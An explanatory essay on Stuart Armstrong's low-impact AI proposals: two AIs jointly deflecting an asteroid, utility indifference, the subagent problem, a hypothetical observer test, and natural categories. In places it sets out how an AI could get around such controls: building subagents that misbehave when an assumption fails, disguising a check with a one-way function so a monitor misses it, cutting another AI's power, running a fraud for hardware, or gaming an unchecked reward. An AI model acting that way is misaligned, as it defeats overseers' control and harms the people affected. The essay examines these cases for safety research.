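# Stuart Armstrong's "High impact from low impact, continued": combining low-impact AIs to do large tasks

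## The original proposal: two low-impact AIs and one asteroid

*High impact from low impact continued* is a post of a few hundred words that Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, published on the forum LessWrong on 28 April 2015. In it, he tries to fix a proposal he had posted there eleven days earlier. Both posts are about low-impact AIs (Armstrong also says "reduced impact"), meaning AIs whose goals include a strong motive to leave the world much as it would have been without them. Such an AI would be safer than one without this motive, but much less useful, since people would mostly want a very capable AI to make large changes to the world. Armstrong proposed dividing one large task between two low-impact AIs and having each act on the assumption that the other is not working. Each then does something that would be trivial if the other were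 not working, but because both are working, their actions together have a large effect.

### What a low-impact AI is

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, start from goals that look harmless, such as filtering the spam from an email account or curing one person's cancer. An AI could achieve these goals by shutting down the internet or killing the patient. The usual remedy is to write exceptions into the goal (don't kill anyone, don't imprison anyone), but a more powerful AI has more ways to do harm and so needs a longer list. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed limiting the size of the AI's effect on the world instead, whatever the effect is. If that worked, the list wouldn't have to be complete, and an AI carelessly told to make paperclips would make only a few more.

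They write the AI's overall goal as

U = u − μR

where u is the task, R is the impact penalty (a measure of how much the AI changes the world) and μ is a number that sets how heavily the penalty counts. They want u bounded, with a top score that the AI can come close to without much difficulty. Otherwise the AI could accept a huge penalty in return for an even larger gain on the task. R has no upper bound.

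R measures change against a baseline, the world in which the AI was never turned on. To make that world a real possibility, the designers send the power-on signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. R compares the forecast of the world given that the signal got through with the forecast given that the gas blocked it. One way to do this is to pick millions or billions of unrelated quantities and take the largest gap between the two forecasts over all combinations of their values. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest quantities such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. An AI that tried to take over the world would disturb some of them. Because R compares forecasts, it doesn't count effects the AI could not have foreseen. For example, an AI that tips a very close election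 by serving a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits has still had low impact.

### Why it does nothing important

Armstrong had tried an earlier version in February 2013, in *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*. In that design, one AI writes the program for a second AI, which sits in a box and may build a paperclip. A random process decides, at even odds, whether the program reaches the second AI, and the penalty is the difference between the two resulting futures. After an hour, an antimatter bomb destroys the box and its contents, including any paperclip, so that the second AI's work leaves no trace. Armstrong put off the question of how to get useful work out of the design. One commenter doubted that this was possible, arguing that anything worth having changes the future, so a score of 1 on the task would bring a penalty far above 1 and the AI would do best to produce nothing.

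Armstrong and Levinstein think it would be unsafe to start with a μ so large that the AI stays idle and then lower it until the AI does something useful, because nobody knows where the useful range lies or how wide it is. A million small steps might all leave the AI idle, and the next might skip the useful range and make it dangerous. There may be no useful range at all. News that the AI had done something could by itself alter AI research or economic policy, and an AI able to foresee this would have to choose between doing nothing and having a large impact.

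Another option is to exempt the AI's output from the penalty. The designers let the AI send a message, have a random generator send one in the baseline world (so that every message is possible there), and compute R as though the same message had been sent in both worlds. The penalty still applies if the AI escapes or builds a secret factory, but it no longer covers the message's effects, and a message from a very capable AI could do a great deal of harm. Armstrong thought the exemption was a bit of a cheat, and the April 2015 scheme was his attempt to avoid it.

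### The asteroid

An asteroid is on course for Earth, and a laser could destroy it if given the right x- and y-coordinates. A single low-impact AI would not supply both, because saving the planet would be a very large impact. So the operators ask AI X for the x-coordinate and AI Y for the y-coordinate. AI X assumes ¬Y, meaning that AI Y is off or that noise has scrambled its signal. AI Y likewise assumes ¬X.

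AI X is rewarded for sending the correct x-coordinate. Given ¬Y, the laser receives a wrong y-coordinate, so it misses regardless of what AI X sends, and the asteroid arrives as expected. Sending the correct x-coordinate therefore changes almost nothing and incurs a penalty close to zero, so AI X sends it. AI Y reasons the same way about the y-coordinate, given ¬X. In fact, both AIs are on and both coordinates are correct, so the laser hits the asteroid.

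Armstrong and Levinstein retell the story with Alice and Bob in place of AI X and AI Y, and define "assumption" more exactly. Alice is indifferent, or nearly so, to how things turn out in any world where Bob is on. Even if Alice is almost certain that Bob is on, Alice chooses based only on the worlds where Bob is off. Alice therefore has conditional low impact, meaning low impact in worlds where the assumed event holds, with no guarantee about other worlds. The operators make it very unlikely that either AI really is off. Armstrong and Levinstein hold that the scheme still rules out the bad kinds of impact, such as an escape or something dangerous hidden in the coordinates, because Alice would be penalised for these in the worlds where Bob is off. That argument covers only harms that would show up in those worlds, and most of the scheme's problems come from this limitation.

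Some invented numbers illustrate how much the proposal depends on the assumption. Suppose AI X scores u = 1 for giving the right x-coordinate and 0 for staying silent. Its penalty is 100 times the probability that its answer causes the asteroid to be deflected. AI Y is on with probability 0.999, and a scrambled y-signal still leads to a hit by luck one time in a million.

| | Chance of a hit if AI X answers | Score for answering | Score for silence |
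|---|---|---|---|
| No assumption | 0.999 | 1 − 99.9 = −98.9 | 0 |
| Assuming ¬Y | 0.000001 | 1 − 0.0001 = 0.9999 | 0 |

Without the assumption, AI X doesn't answer and the asteroid hits Earth. With it, answering is clearly the better choice for AI X. With these numbers, AI X stops answering once it puts the chance of hitting the asteroid above 1%. One of the first commenters objected that AI X would surely give some weight to the operators getting the right y-coordinate through another channel. It should, and a weight above 1% would be enough to stop it from answering. The assumption therefore has to cover every likely source of a good y-coordinate, not only AI Y.

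### Acting on an assumption without believing it

Several readers thought the scheme was an attempt to fool an AI smarter than its makers. One sarcastically congratulated Armstrong on outsmarting an AI, and said a capable one would suspect such a trick and send a wrong coordinate as a precaution. Another thought that an AI that could not trust what humans told it might kill them all so that nobody could trick it into a large impact again. Armstrong answers that nobody is fooling AI X, which may know that AI Y is on. Its designers shape its goal so that it acts as if ¬Y, using methods he had described in two posts the month before.

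He called one device "false thermodynamic miracles". A signal runs down a wire through a noisy gas. Almost always it arrives intact, but very rarely the molecules happen to erase it and write a random signal in its place. The designers give the AI a utility equal to the same constant C in every world where this miracle does not happen. Its expected score is then

P(no miracle) × C + P(miracle) × (utility given the miracle)

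and because its actions can change only the last factor, it behaves exactly as it would if the miracle were certain. Now suppose the wire carries a 100-bit code that switches on a second AI. Random bits would match the code with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the first AI plans for a world in which the second stays off. The operators send the code, it arrives, and the second AI comes on. The first AI expected as much. One kind of world that matters to its score is still left, the kind in which the gas erased the code and by coincidence wrote the very same code again, and it carries on as though that had happened.

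Armstrong's *Utility vs Probability*, from 27 March 2015, gives the general rule. The expected utility of an action a splits over any event E that the AI cannot affect:

u(a) = P(E) × u(a given E) + P(¬E) × u(a given ¬E)

To make the AI act as if the odds of E were doubled, a designer can double P(E) relative to P(¬E), or leave the probabilities alone and double the utilities in the worlds where E happens. Either way, those worlds count twice as much relative to the others, so both methods make the AI rank its actions in the same order. Multiplying by zero instead of two gives the miracle device.

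A commenter asked how false beliefs could be dangerous and altered utilities safe if the two changes always lead to the same behaviour. Armstrong had no case in which the two kinds of AI behaved differently. He said that an AI in a world it takes to be impossible seemed riskier than one in a world it cannot improve or worsen, and that changing one probability forces changes to all the related ones, whereas a change to utilities is consistent from the start. The commenter was right about behaviour. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, later proved the equivalence for the extreme case, where the agent acts as if an event could never happen. In their example, an agent convinced that a coin can only land tails will bet on tails at any odds, and so will an agent with accurate beliefs whose reward is a fixed constant whenever the coin lands heads.

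The proof requires the event to be unriggable, Armstrong and O'Rourke's term for an event whose probability the agent cannot change. If the agent can change it, the value of the constant matters. In the asteroid example, if the constant is 0, AI X scores 0.9999 when AI Y is off and 0 when AI Y is on. An AI X that could reach AI Y's power cable would then have a reason to cut it, whereas a constant of 2 would give it a reason to guard the cable. *Utility vs Probability* considers a constant that balances the two sides in expectation, but finding it requires access to the AI's probability estimates, and the balance can fail again once an earlier event has changed what is at stake.

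Where the condition holds, the device works, at least in small formal models. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later earns reward for serving drinks to people who wear one. Humans check the ID of only 1% of the attendees. A robot that adds the two rewards together gives everybody a wristband, because its expected reward is then 0.99, compared with about 0.50 if it gives them only to people who look old enough. If the designers set its reward to zero whenever no human checks, it acts as if a check were certain, and gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) applies the same device to a question-answering AI, which earns reward only on the rare occasions when its answer goes to an automatic marker and no human sees it, so it can earn reward by answering correctly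 but not by manipulating its readers.

So the objection that the proposal relies on outsmarting an AI fails, even when it includes worries about "I know that you know" reasoning. The version in which AI X kills everyone also fails, because that would have an enormous impact in the worlds where ¬Y holds, and AI X has nothing to gain from it in the other worlds.

### Objections that survive

A reader asked why designers need two AIs if they can make one act on any assumption they like. Armstrong replied that "deflect the asteroid without undue impact" is hard to define, while low impact on its own seems easier and false belief much easier, so it makes sense to build the hard concept from the easier ones. This explains why the design combines low impact with false belief better than it explains why there are two AIs. A single AI that assumed nobody would read its answer could give both coordinates,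 and the 2017 question-answering design works more or less this way. The second AI seems to allow a tighter impact penalty. Under ¬Y, people do receive AI X's number and may act on it, so a number chosen to manipulate them counts as impact. An AI that assumes it has no readers isn't penalized for its effect on them, so the designers have to rely on its having no motive to manipulate them.

When Armstrong (2017), in *[LINK] Paper on reduced impact ideas* shared the paper, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected to the example. Given a formal mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, a safe AI that only does mathematics could find the coordinates. Without such a model, the AI has to work out the physics, and "the correct x-coordinate" may itself be a dangerous goal, which the AI could pursue through some route of influence that nobody intended. A reply in *Link paper on reduced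 impact ideas*, the LessWrong copy of the thread, was that the asteroid only illustrates how two uncoordinated AIs can combine. That is a fair answer to the first half of Kosoy's objection, but it doesn't address the danger of an unintended route. The penalty ought to catch such a route if its effects would show up under ¬Y, but it can't otherwise.

The most damaging comment, made as a joke, was that AI X could start a Ponzi scheme (a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money) to buy itself computing hardware. Given ¬Y, the asteroid hits and wipes out the consequences of nearly everything that came before. If AI X sold only to people who would otherwise have left their money in savings until the collision, it would calculate that the fraud changes almost nothing. But the laser hits, so the world survives and the fraud continues. Armstrong's 2013 design included a bomb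 in the box to erase whatever the AI did there. Given ¬Y, the asteroid serves the same purpose, but in reality it never strikes. Designers could reduce the problem somewhat by picking tasks whose failure is less catastrophic. But the larger the effect they want from the pair of AIs, the more the world AI X plans for will differ from the one it is in.

### Questions that do not come in halves

The laser needs two numbers, so the work can be split between two AIs. Most problems don't divide so easily, and the answer to a yes-or-no question seems too small to divide, since each AI would have to give less than one bit. A commenter, jimrandomh, found a way to do it. The method pairs the question that matters, Q, with a second yes-or-no question, H. H must be of no consequence to anyone, AIs but not humans must be able to answer it reliably, and the probability that its answer is "yes" must be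 one half. AI X sends the exclusive-or (xor) of the two answers, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree, and assumes that AI Y will send a coin flip. AI Y sends the answer to H and assumes that AI X will send a coin flip. The operators take the xor of the two messages, which gives the answer to Q.

| Q | H | AI X sends Q xor H | AI Y sends H | Xor of the two messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
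| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last column always equals the first. This is the one-time pad of cryptography, with H as the key, so H must be equally likely to be "yes" or "no". If H came out "yes" nine times in ten, anyone could guess Q from AI X's message alone with 90% accuracy, and sending the message would no longer be low impact given ¬Y. With a fresh H for every bit, the method works for messages of any length, so it can be used for far more than lasers.

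The generalisation still covers only messages. Armstrong called it interesting and said the next step was to allow more interaction between the AI and the world while keeping impact low. That interaction raises the weakness he had named in the first post, which is subagents. A subagent is any robot, program or other agent that an AI builds or starts to act for it. AI X's goal constrains only what happens in the worlds where ¬Y holds, so AI X could build a subagent that behaves well if AI Y is off and goes completely wild if AI Y is on, as it almost certainly is. *New(ish) AI control ideas*, Armstrong's index of his proposals, had already listed instability "under subagent creation" among the stock reasons for dismissing almost any plan to control an AI.

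## The follow-up: a robot that is safe only while the assumption holds

Armstrong mentioned the subagent problem briefly at the end of *High impact from low impact*, the first of the two asteroid posts. In the follow-up, he starts with it and calls it a critical flaw. AI X can send the x-coordinate itself, or it can build a robot that sends the coordinate if AI Y is off and does something else if AI Y is on. AI X's goal gives it no reason to prefer either option.

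AI X neither gains nor loses if the robot runs wild, so what the robot does when AI Y is on depends on how AI X happened to write the program. Armstrong and Levinstein describe one way this could go wrong, in which the two AIs are themselves mobile robots. Each will see the other working but have to act as if it were off. Each will then need complicated explanations for what it sees, and nobody can say what it will do, though it probably won't keep aiming a laser. A robot that inherited AI X's assumption would be in the same position as soon as it met AI Y.

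The flaw matters less if the operators take only a number from AI X. But many large tasks need something that can move around and deal with what it finds, and Armstrong thought the danger was greatest in these more general situations. In July 2015, he returned to the asteroid example in *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact*, where the AIs write the motivation of a mobile robot.

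### Why the robot might be safe anyway

Armstrong answers that AI X's goal does guarantee a harmless, low-impact robot if ¬Y is true, because otherwise AI X would lose score. AI X can't predict every situation the robot will meet, so it has to give the robot some general form of caution instead of writing out a safe response to each one. The robot is then probably safe in situations AI X never considered. So if the robot behaves the same way whether or not AI Y is on, it should also be safe in the real world, where AI Y is on.

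If the impact penalty works, the guarantee under ¬Y follows directly. The claim about general caution is a guess, which Armstrong hedges with "probably". It is reasonable for a robot that will spend weeks among people, since a short general rule is easier to write than a list of a million cases. It is weaker for a very capable AI, which can foresee more cases and so needs a general rule less.

AI X also weighs each situation by its probability given ¬Y, so it has little reason to prepare the robot for a world where the laser hits. In the earlier invented numbers, a scrambled y-signal still leads to a hit one time in a million. Suppose the robot would incur a penalty of 1,000 after a hit, and AI X could prevent this by giving up 0.01 of its task score. Prevention would reduce the expected penalty by 1,000 × 0.000001 = 0.001, a tenth of the score AI X would give up, so AI X doesn't do it. In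 reality AI Y is on with probability 0.999, and the robot will almost certainly be in a world where the laser has hit.

The last step has a gap too, because the same behaviour can have different effects in different worlds. A robot could run the Ponzi scheme from the comments on the first post in the same way whether AI Y was on or off. Requiring the same behaviour under Y and ¬Y rules out a robot that changes its behaviour when AI Y is on, but it allows behaviour that was harmless only because the world was about to end. Armstrong doesn't address this case in the follow-up.

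### The child who is quiet at midnight

To get a robot that behaves the same way in both cases, Armstrong adapted an idea from *Restrictions that are hard to hack*, posted on 9 March 2015. In that post, a parent sends a child to play quietly in their room and warns, "I'll be checking up on you!" The child knows the parent will look in briefly at midnight and then leave. The child can play quietly the whole time, or be as noisy as they like until 23:59, keep silent for two minutes and then start again. Armstrong describes the first option as obeying the spirit of the law and the second as obeying the letter.

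He noticed that the noisy child reveals much more than the quiet one. Anyone who heard the noise stop just before midnight and resume just after could work out that something unusual happens at midnight, and that somebody would probably punish noise then. They could learn neither from a child who is quiet all evening. If the parent dropped the check, two minutes of silence would be pointless, but playing quietly would still be sensible.

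Armstrong thought it unpromising to restrict an AI's behaviour, because a smart AI could behave in whatever way would trick its controllers. He applied the idea to motivations instead. An AI called A(u), with motivation u, builds a subagent B(v), with motivation v. A(u) chooses the evidence that B(v) starts with. B(v) receives more evidence later, which A(u) can predict and may be able to constrain. B(v) must also pass some restriction before it can do anything of consequence. It obeys the spirit of that restriction if it meets three conditions:

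1. B(v) does not violate the restriction.
2. The evidence and the motivation v would be much the same if the restriction were absent or slightly different, and B(v)'s expected utility would be comparable.
3. It is very difficult to deduce the restriction from the evidence, the design of B and the motivation v.

The noisy child meets only the first. Armstrong suggested using his false thermodynamic miracles to define what it means for the restriction to be absent or different. He also suggested using a hypothetical smarter AI to look for traces of the restriction in the evidence and the motivation.

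### An observer that nobody has to build

In the follow-up, the smarter AI becomes C, a hypothetical superintelligence that observes AI X's output. Armstrong asks whether C could deduce that the difference between Y and ¬Y is important in that output. He also gives a more exact version. C knows that AI X is assuming some event ¬Z but doesn't know what Z is, and it tries to deduce that Z is Y. Armstrong proposes to program AI X so that C would fail, which gives AI X's utility three components:

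- doing what the operators want, which here means supplying the correct x-coordinate;
- having low impact given ¬Z;
- keeping C from deducing that Z is Y.

In the notation of Armstrong and Levinstein, this would be something like U = u − μR − νD, where D is how much C learns about Z from the output and ν sets how heavily that counts. Armstrong gives no formula for D, but a measure in his paper with Levinstein could supply one. They consider defining low impact as undetectability. If nobody today can tell from all the surviving evidence whether a certain person lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably had very little impact. To quantify this, they imagine giving an ideal reasoner random samples of data from the future and ask what share of the data it needs before the sample is over ten times as probable with the AI on as with the AI off, or the reverse. Designers could similarly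 measure how much of AI X's output C would have to read before the odds that Z is Y reached ten to one.

C doesn't have to exist, since AI X only needs to estimate what C would deduce. That is still difficult, because AI X has to predict the conclusions of a reasoner smarter than itself, and if it underestimates C, it will also underestimate how much its output reveals. Two days after the midnight post, in *A counterfactual and hypothetical note on AI safety design*, Armstrong parodied his own habit of filling designs with agents that don't exist, and then defended it. He wanted to replace problems like defining human happiness with problems like defining a counterfactual or pinpointing an AI's motivation, which he thought should be fundamentally easier. For the time being, he was more interested in objections that a design wouldn't work than in objections that nobody could build it. So it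 makes sense to assume that AI X can estimate C's deductions and ask whether the test would separate safe robots from dangerous ones.

### Three robots

Take three invented robots that AI X might build.

| Robot | What it does given ¬Y | What it does given Y | What C finds in its program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aiming robot | Sends the x-coordinate and shuts down | The same | Nothing about AI Y |
| Checking robot | Sends the x-coordinate and shuts down | Detects AI Y's signal and copies itself without limit | An instruction to look for AI Y's signal |
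| Watching robot | Sends the x-coordinate, sees that the asteroid is still coming and shuts down | Sees that the laser has hit and copies itself without limit | An instruction about the asteroid, nothing about AI Y |

The aiming robot passes and the checking robot fails, as they should. The checking robot is safe only while the assumption holds, and its program shows the condition that would change its behavior.

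The watching robot is a harder case, although C would probably catch it in this crude form, because C knows that the laser needs two coordinates. If C found an instruction that applies only after a hit, it could look into why AI X expected the laser to miss, and would soon trace this to the missing y-coordinate. But the robot could react to something less obvious. If the asteroid would have ended civilisation, then next year's stock prices and birthday parties are also signs that AI Y was on, so a robot that responds to anything at all next year is indirectly responding to Y.

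The designers would want some of those responses. For example, a sensible robot stops aiming once the laser has hit. C therefore can't treat every reaction to a stand-in as a fault. It would have to tell harmless reactions from dangerous ones, but low impact was attractive because nobody would have to define what is dangerous. Armstrong requires that the robot's programming not mention Y or its features, "explicitly or implicitly", and most of the difficulty is in ruling out implicit mentions. Six weeks later, in *The president didn't die*, he himself pointed out that an AI forbidden to condition on an event can condition on things closely tied to it, such as news reports, or build another AI that checks.

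Even the aiming robot can fail the more exact version of the test if C also knows that AI X is low-impact. C sees AI X supply the correct x-coordinate for a laser aimed at an asteroid about to hit Earth. A low-impact AI wouldn't knowingly save the planet, so C can infer that the laser misses whenever ¬Z holds, and that Z probably has to do with the y-coordinate. The useful part of the output would reveal Y even if AI X sent only the number and built no robot. Designers could ignore whatever the number alone reveals and penalise only the rest, much as Armstrong and Levinstein exempt an AI's message from the impact penalty, but it is less clear what they should ignore when the output is a robot.

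A pass would also be weak evidence of safety, because C can miss a real dependence on Y. Suppose a 100-bit code switches AI Y on, as in the thermodynamic miracle example. The robot could carry a scrambled version of the code, made with a one-way function (one that is easy to compute but nobody knows a practical way to reverse). It could apply the same function to every signal it picks up and change its behaviour when the results match. C would see that the robot was waiting for something and might suspect a dependence on Y, but it might have to try up to 2¹⁰⁰ codes to confirm this. The third component penalises only what C can deduce, so hiding the dependence avoids the penalty just as removing the dependence does. In Armstrong's favour, AI X doesn't care about the worlds where AI Y is on, and leaving out a check is less work than disguising one. The test would therefore be better at removing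 a dependence that AI X had included carelessly than one that some agent wanted to keep.

### Objections to the borrowed idea

Armstrong later added a correction to *Restrictions that are hard to hack*, saying that the method didn't seem to work as stated, or could at least lead to unexpected behaviour. His example is the restriction that all paperclips must contain gold. An AI could tell its subagent that every paperclip must have a certain commercial value, and let it discover that gold is the best material. Or it could tell the subagent to leave the iron unpurified, so that each paperclip contains a few atoms of gold. Neither instruction mentions gold and both seem valid, but they could result in very different behaviour.

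The asteroid robot could go wrong in the same way. Without mentioning AI Y, AI X might tell it to disturb people as little as possible, or to keep the future as it was going to be. Given ¬Y, either instruction keeps the robot harmless. Given Y, the laser hits, and a robot trying to preserve a future in which the asteroid strikes Earth might try to undo the rescue. Armstrong and Levinstein worry about a milder case, in which a subagent's idea of low impact comes to include not giving the correct coordinates.

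A terrible act can also reveal nothing about the restriction. Armstrong noted that if A(u)'s only goal were to hide the restriction, it might blow up the planet. Its other goal, to do something useful, rules this out, but even that goal may not prevent a terrible act. If the task is to cure cancer and the restriction is that nobody complains about the AI's plans in 100 years, killing everyone satisfies both. Armstrong thought a requirement that human hearts keep beating would be harder to get around, because most ways of killing everyone while keeping their hearts beating would reveal the requirement. He admitted that lobotomised bodies would satisfy it, so people would still have to choose restrictions with care. The follow-up offers better protection because AI X must also have low impact given ¬Y, which rules out blowing up the planet. But a robot that is destructive only when AI Y is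 on could still meet this condition, so C's test is the only defence against it.

One commenter argued that designers can't call behaviour uninformative without saying which restrictions are possible and how likely each one is. If the only possibilities are that the restriction exists or doesn't, the AI has to satisfy it in every case, and the designers gain nothing beyond the restriction itself. The commenter thought that with a wider range of possibilities, the method was no better than having the AI care about an unknown requirement from that range. This would mean telling the child that the check could come at any time.

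Another reader compared the noisy child to a statistical model that fits its data too closely. This reader suggested that the child imagine checks at 11:59, 11:58 and so on, and be ready for all of them, which means playing quietly the whole time. A different reader restated the third condition in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, and expected the subagent to satisfy the real restriction along with whichever of the other possible restrictions were most convenient to satisfy together.

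An unknown requirement works in the child example but not in the asteroid example. Designers could require AI X to have low impact under each of many conditions, such as AI Y being off, the laser being unplugged or the sky being too cloudy. But they couldn't include the condition the robot will work under, which is that AI Y is on, because AI X would then not send the coordinate. C's test is at least meant to make the robot safe when AI Y is on, without requiring AI X to have low impact then.

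Armstrong replied to the commenter that the restriction is fixed, and that only an observer who has to deduce it from the evidence, the design and the motivation faces a range of possible restrictions. But he added that the approach seemed "very wobbly" and that he no longer saw much potential in it. It is unclear whether he wrote this before or after 28 April, so the follow-up may have been a second attempt at an idea he had largely given up on, or he may have lost his optimism after writing it. He also added a note to *New(ish) AI control ideas* saying that he had "big doubts" about the approach.

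Armstrong wrote that the idea in the follow-up still needed development and had holes to patch, but that he felt it had potential. Readers gave the follow-up 4 points on LessWrong, compared with 11 for the first asteroid post and 9 for the post about the child. In June he returned to the problem in a more general form, with the death of a US president as the assumed event.

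## Attempts to extend safe behaviour beyond the assumed case

Armstrong restated the problem without the laser on 8 June 2015, in *Help needed: nice AIs and presidential deaths*. An AI behaves safely (he says "nicely") if some event F happens, but F almost certainly won't happen. Nobody can define "safely", so the designers can't tell the AI to be safe when F doesn't happen. Armstrong wanted to extend the safe behaviour to that case without defining it. In the asteroid example, F for AI X is the event that AI Y is off.

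### The president and the warmonger

Armstrong's example of F is the death of the US president from natural causes on 1 April. This matters a good deal, but it doesn't outweigh everything else the way an asteroid impact would. It is also very public, whereas his thermodynamic miracles depend on accidents too small for anyone to notice, such as noise in a wire. No small accident could kill a president and leave the world looking as if nothing had happened. When a commenter suggested a miracle that turns the vice president into a copy of the president, Armstrong replied that he had picked the example because the miracle was so hard to define.

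Suppose the vice president is a warmonger who would start a nuclear war on taking office. A coup by the AI on 2 April would be beneficial if the president had died, but pointless and harmful if the president were alive. One reader proposed a line of code that makes the coup conditional on the president's death. Armstrong answered that designers can patch this case because they know about it, but it is only one example of a general problem.

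Another reader called the problem ill-posed. Extending the AI's good behaviour means modifying the AI, and without a definition of good behaviour nobody can say which modifications extend it. Armstrong thought designers might manage it anyway, and the reader asked how they would know they had succeeded. Designers could test a method on cases where people already agree on the answer, such as the coup, but that would prove little about cases nobody had thought of. Another worry was that safety given F might be a coincidence, like a pencil balanced on its tip. That doesn't apply to the asteroid scheme, where the impact penalty produces the safety.

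### Six failed solutions

Two days later Armstrong published six solutions he had considered and rejected. The simplest was to hope that safe behaviour extends by itself. This would happen if the AI's rule were "launch a coup if the vice president becomes president". But "launch a coup on 2 April" produces the same behaviour whenever F holds, so the AI has no reason to prefer the safer rule.

Designers could instead make the AI believe in F whatever the evidence. It would then have to believe in a conspiracy to hide the president's death, and in a larger one each time it investigated and found nothing. Daniel Dewey suggested letting the AI keep accurate models and switching ¬F to F in each of them just before it makes a prediction. If F leads to nuclear war, this AI would plan as if Paris were a crater, even while walking through the intact city. On seeing an army barracks, it would start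 digging under the "rubble" to find out what remains. Changing the AI's utilities instead of its beliefs, as Armstrong had done with AI X, doesn't solve the problem. The AI would know that the president was alive, but it would still plan for the very rare worlds in which the president had died and everything looked normal.

The other three solutions try to keep F out of the AI's reasoning, as the follow-up did when it required a robot whose programming didn't mention AI Y. An AI banned from using F could still infer it from news reports, and Armstrong also mentions combinations of events that would almost never occur together unless F had happened. Suppose F is a president's death, and the signs of it are flags at half-mast across Washington, a sharp fall in share prices and a cancelled summit. If each sign independently has a probability of 0.9 when the president has died and 0.02 otherwise,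 any one of them is 45 times as likely given F, which is suggestive but not conclusive. All three together are about 91,000 times as likely, so the AI would have a nearly perfect test for F even if its designers had banned news reports and obituaries.

Armstrong then tried a Bayes net, a diagram that shows which variables depend directly on which others. The AI may base its decisions on variables such as "nuclear war" or "flower show", but never on F itself. However, without using F, the AI can decide to build a subagent that finds out whether F is true and acts differently depending on the answer. The observer in *High impact from low impact, continued* might catch such a subagent, because the observer reads the program that AI X writes. But a robot whose own program doesn't refer to AI Y could later build a second machine that checks for AI Y, so the test would have to cover everything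 the robot might build.

Designers also cannot simply forbid subagents. Armstrong wrote in *The subagent problem is really hard* (September 2015) that it is almost impossible to define one. A corporation might count, or an employee, or a thousand pieces of code on different computers that sometimes communicate. A pile of rocks with water running through it could be conceptual art or a slow computer. His best attempt was "reactive intelligences with planning abilities", but an AI could build subagents that don't meet the designers' definition of "reactive". He thought impact penalties could help, since they limit what an AI does through its subagents as well as directly. In the asteroid scheme, though, that protection covers only the worlds where F holds.

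The last of the six attempts restricts the AI's values instead of its decisions, requiring it to define its utility only in terms of variables other than F. This works for sensible variables like "nuclear war", but not for ones like "nuclear war if F, and peace if not". An AI with the goal of making this second variable false will prevent war if the president dies and start one if the president lives. Armstrong needed a definition of "concept" that would exclude such variables, and he had told a commenter that he thought a good definition of "concept" could solve the whole problem.

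### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman had described the same difficulty in 1955, using the invented colour word "grue". Scorzato's *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) explains that an object is grue if it is green and observed before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not observed before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and is therefore also grue. Until the date arrives, the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, though they imply different colours for emeralds first seen afterwards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), learning from experience therefore requires distinguishing predicates that can be projected onto new cases from those that can't. The designers of an AI that is safe given F face the same choice of predicates, because all its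 good behaviour comes from cases where F holds and they need to know what it will do when F is false.

Grue's two-part definition doesn't make it less natural than green, because people who grew up with "grue" and its opposite "bleen" (blue before the date, green after) would need two parts to define green. Armstrong concluded that a category is natural only relative to the world its users live in. He imagined a planet where several green suns always shine and a blue sun rises and sets. Diamonds there look green when the blue sun is down and blue when it is up, so the inhabitants call them grue. They can identify some grue objects with a hardness test, without knowing the time of day. On Earth, people can see that an object is green in a lit basement and can read the time from a clock, but they need both facts to tell whether the object is "currently grue". Armstrong's criterion builds on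 this difference in the evidence people expect to find.

### A measure of naturalness

In *Grue, Bleen, and natural categories*, published on 6 July 2015, Armstrong takes F and a true-or-false description of the world, Z (unrelated to the Z in the follow-up). F and Z can be true or false in four combinations, and new evidence shifts probability between them. Evidence about F alone shifts it between the combinations where F is true and those where F is false, and evidence about Z alone does the same for Z. Both kinds are normal, but people should rarely get evidence about whether F and Z *match* without learning anything about either one separately. Such evidence is common when Z is grue-like.

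Armstrong found a quantity that stays fixed under the two normal kinds of change and moves under the suspicious kind:

log[ P(F∧Z|E) × P(¬F∧¬Z|E) / ( P(F∧¬Z|E) × P(¬F∧Z|E) ) ]

Here ∧ means "and", and E is the evidence people expect to find. The expression in the brackets is the odds of Z given F, divided by the odds of Z given ¬F. If its logarithm has zero variance over all the expected evidence, Z is a natural category. For a variable with n possible values instead of two, n − 1 such quantities must stay constant.

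Z can depend on F. In the example of the warmongering vice president, suppose the odds of nuclear war are 1 to 1 if the president dies and 1 to 99 if the president lives, a ratio of 99. If news of a border clash triples the odds in both cases, they become 3 to 1 and 3 to 99, and the ratio is still 99. "Nuclear war" therefore counts as natural even though it depends heavily on F.

For an example of a category that fails, let W be the eruption of a volcano in Iceland in May, which is independent of the president's health. Let p be the probability of W given the evidence and f the probability of F. If Z is simply W, the ratio is

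f·p × (1−f)(1−p) / ( f(1−p) × (1−f)p ) = 1

so its logarithm is always 0 and the variance is 0. Now let Z be "W XOR F", which is true if exactly one of the two happens. The four combinations change places, f cancels again, and the ratio becomes ((1−p)/p)². Its logarithm is 2·ln((1−p)/p), which changes with every piece of news about the volcano. Suppose seismometers are equally likely to put p at 0.1 or at 0.9.

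| Evidence | p | Logarithm for Z = W | Logarithm for Z = W XOR F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet ground | 0.1 | 0 | 4.39 |
| Strong tremors | 0.9 | 0 | −4.39 |
| Variance | | 0 | 19.3 |

With real evidence, even ordinary categories can have a variance above zero. This happens if somebody writes a sentence such as "either the emerald is green and the sun is up, or neither" and a reader believes it even slightly. Armstrong saw no principled way to decide how much variance to allow. A fixed threshold would be risky because the measure depends on how informative the evidence is. If the seismometers only moved p between 0.49 and 0.51, the variance for "W XOR F" would be about 0.006, which looks harmless.

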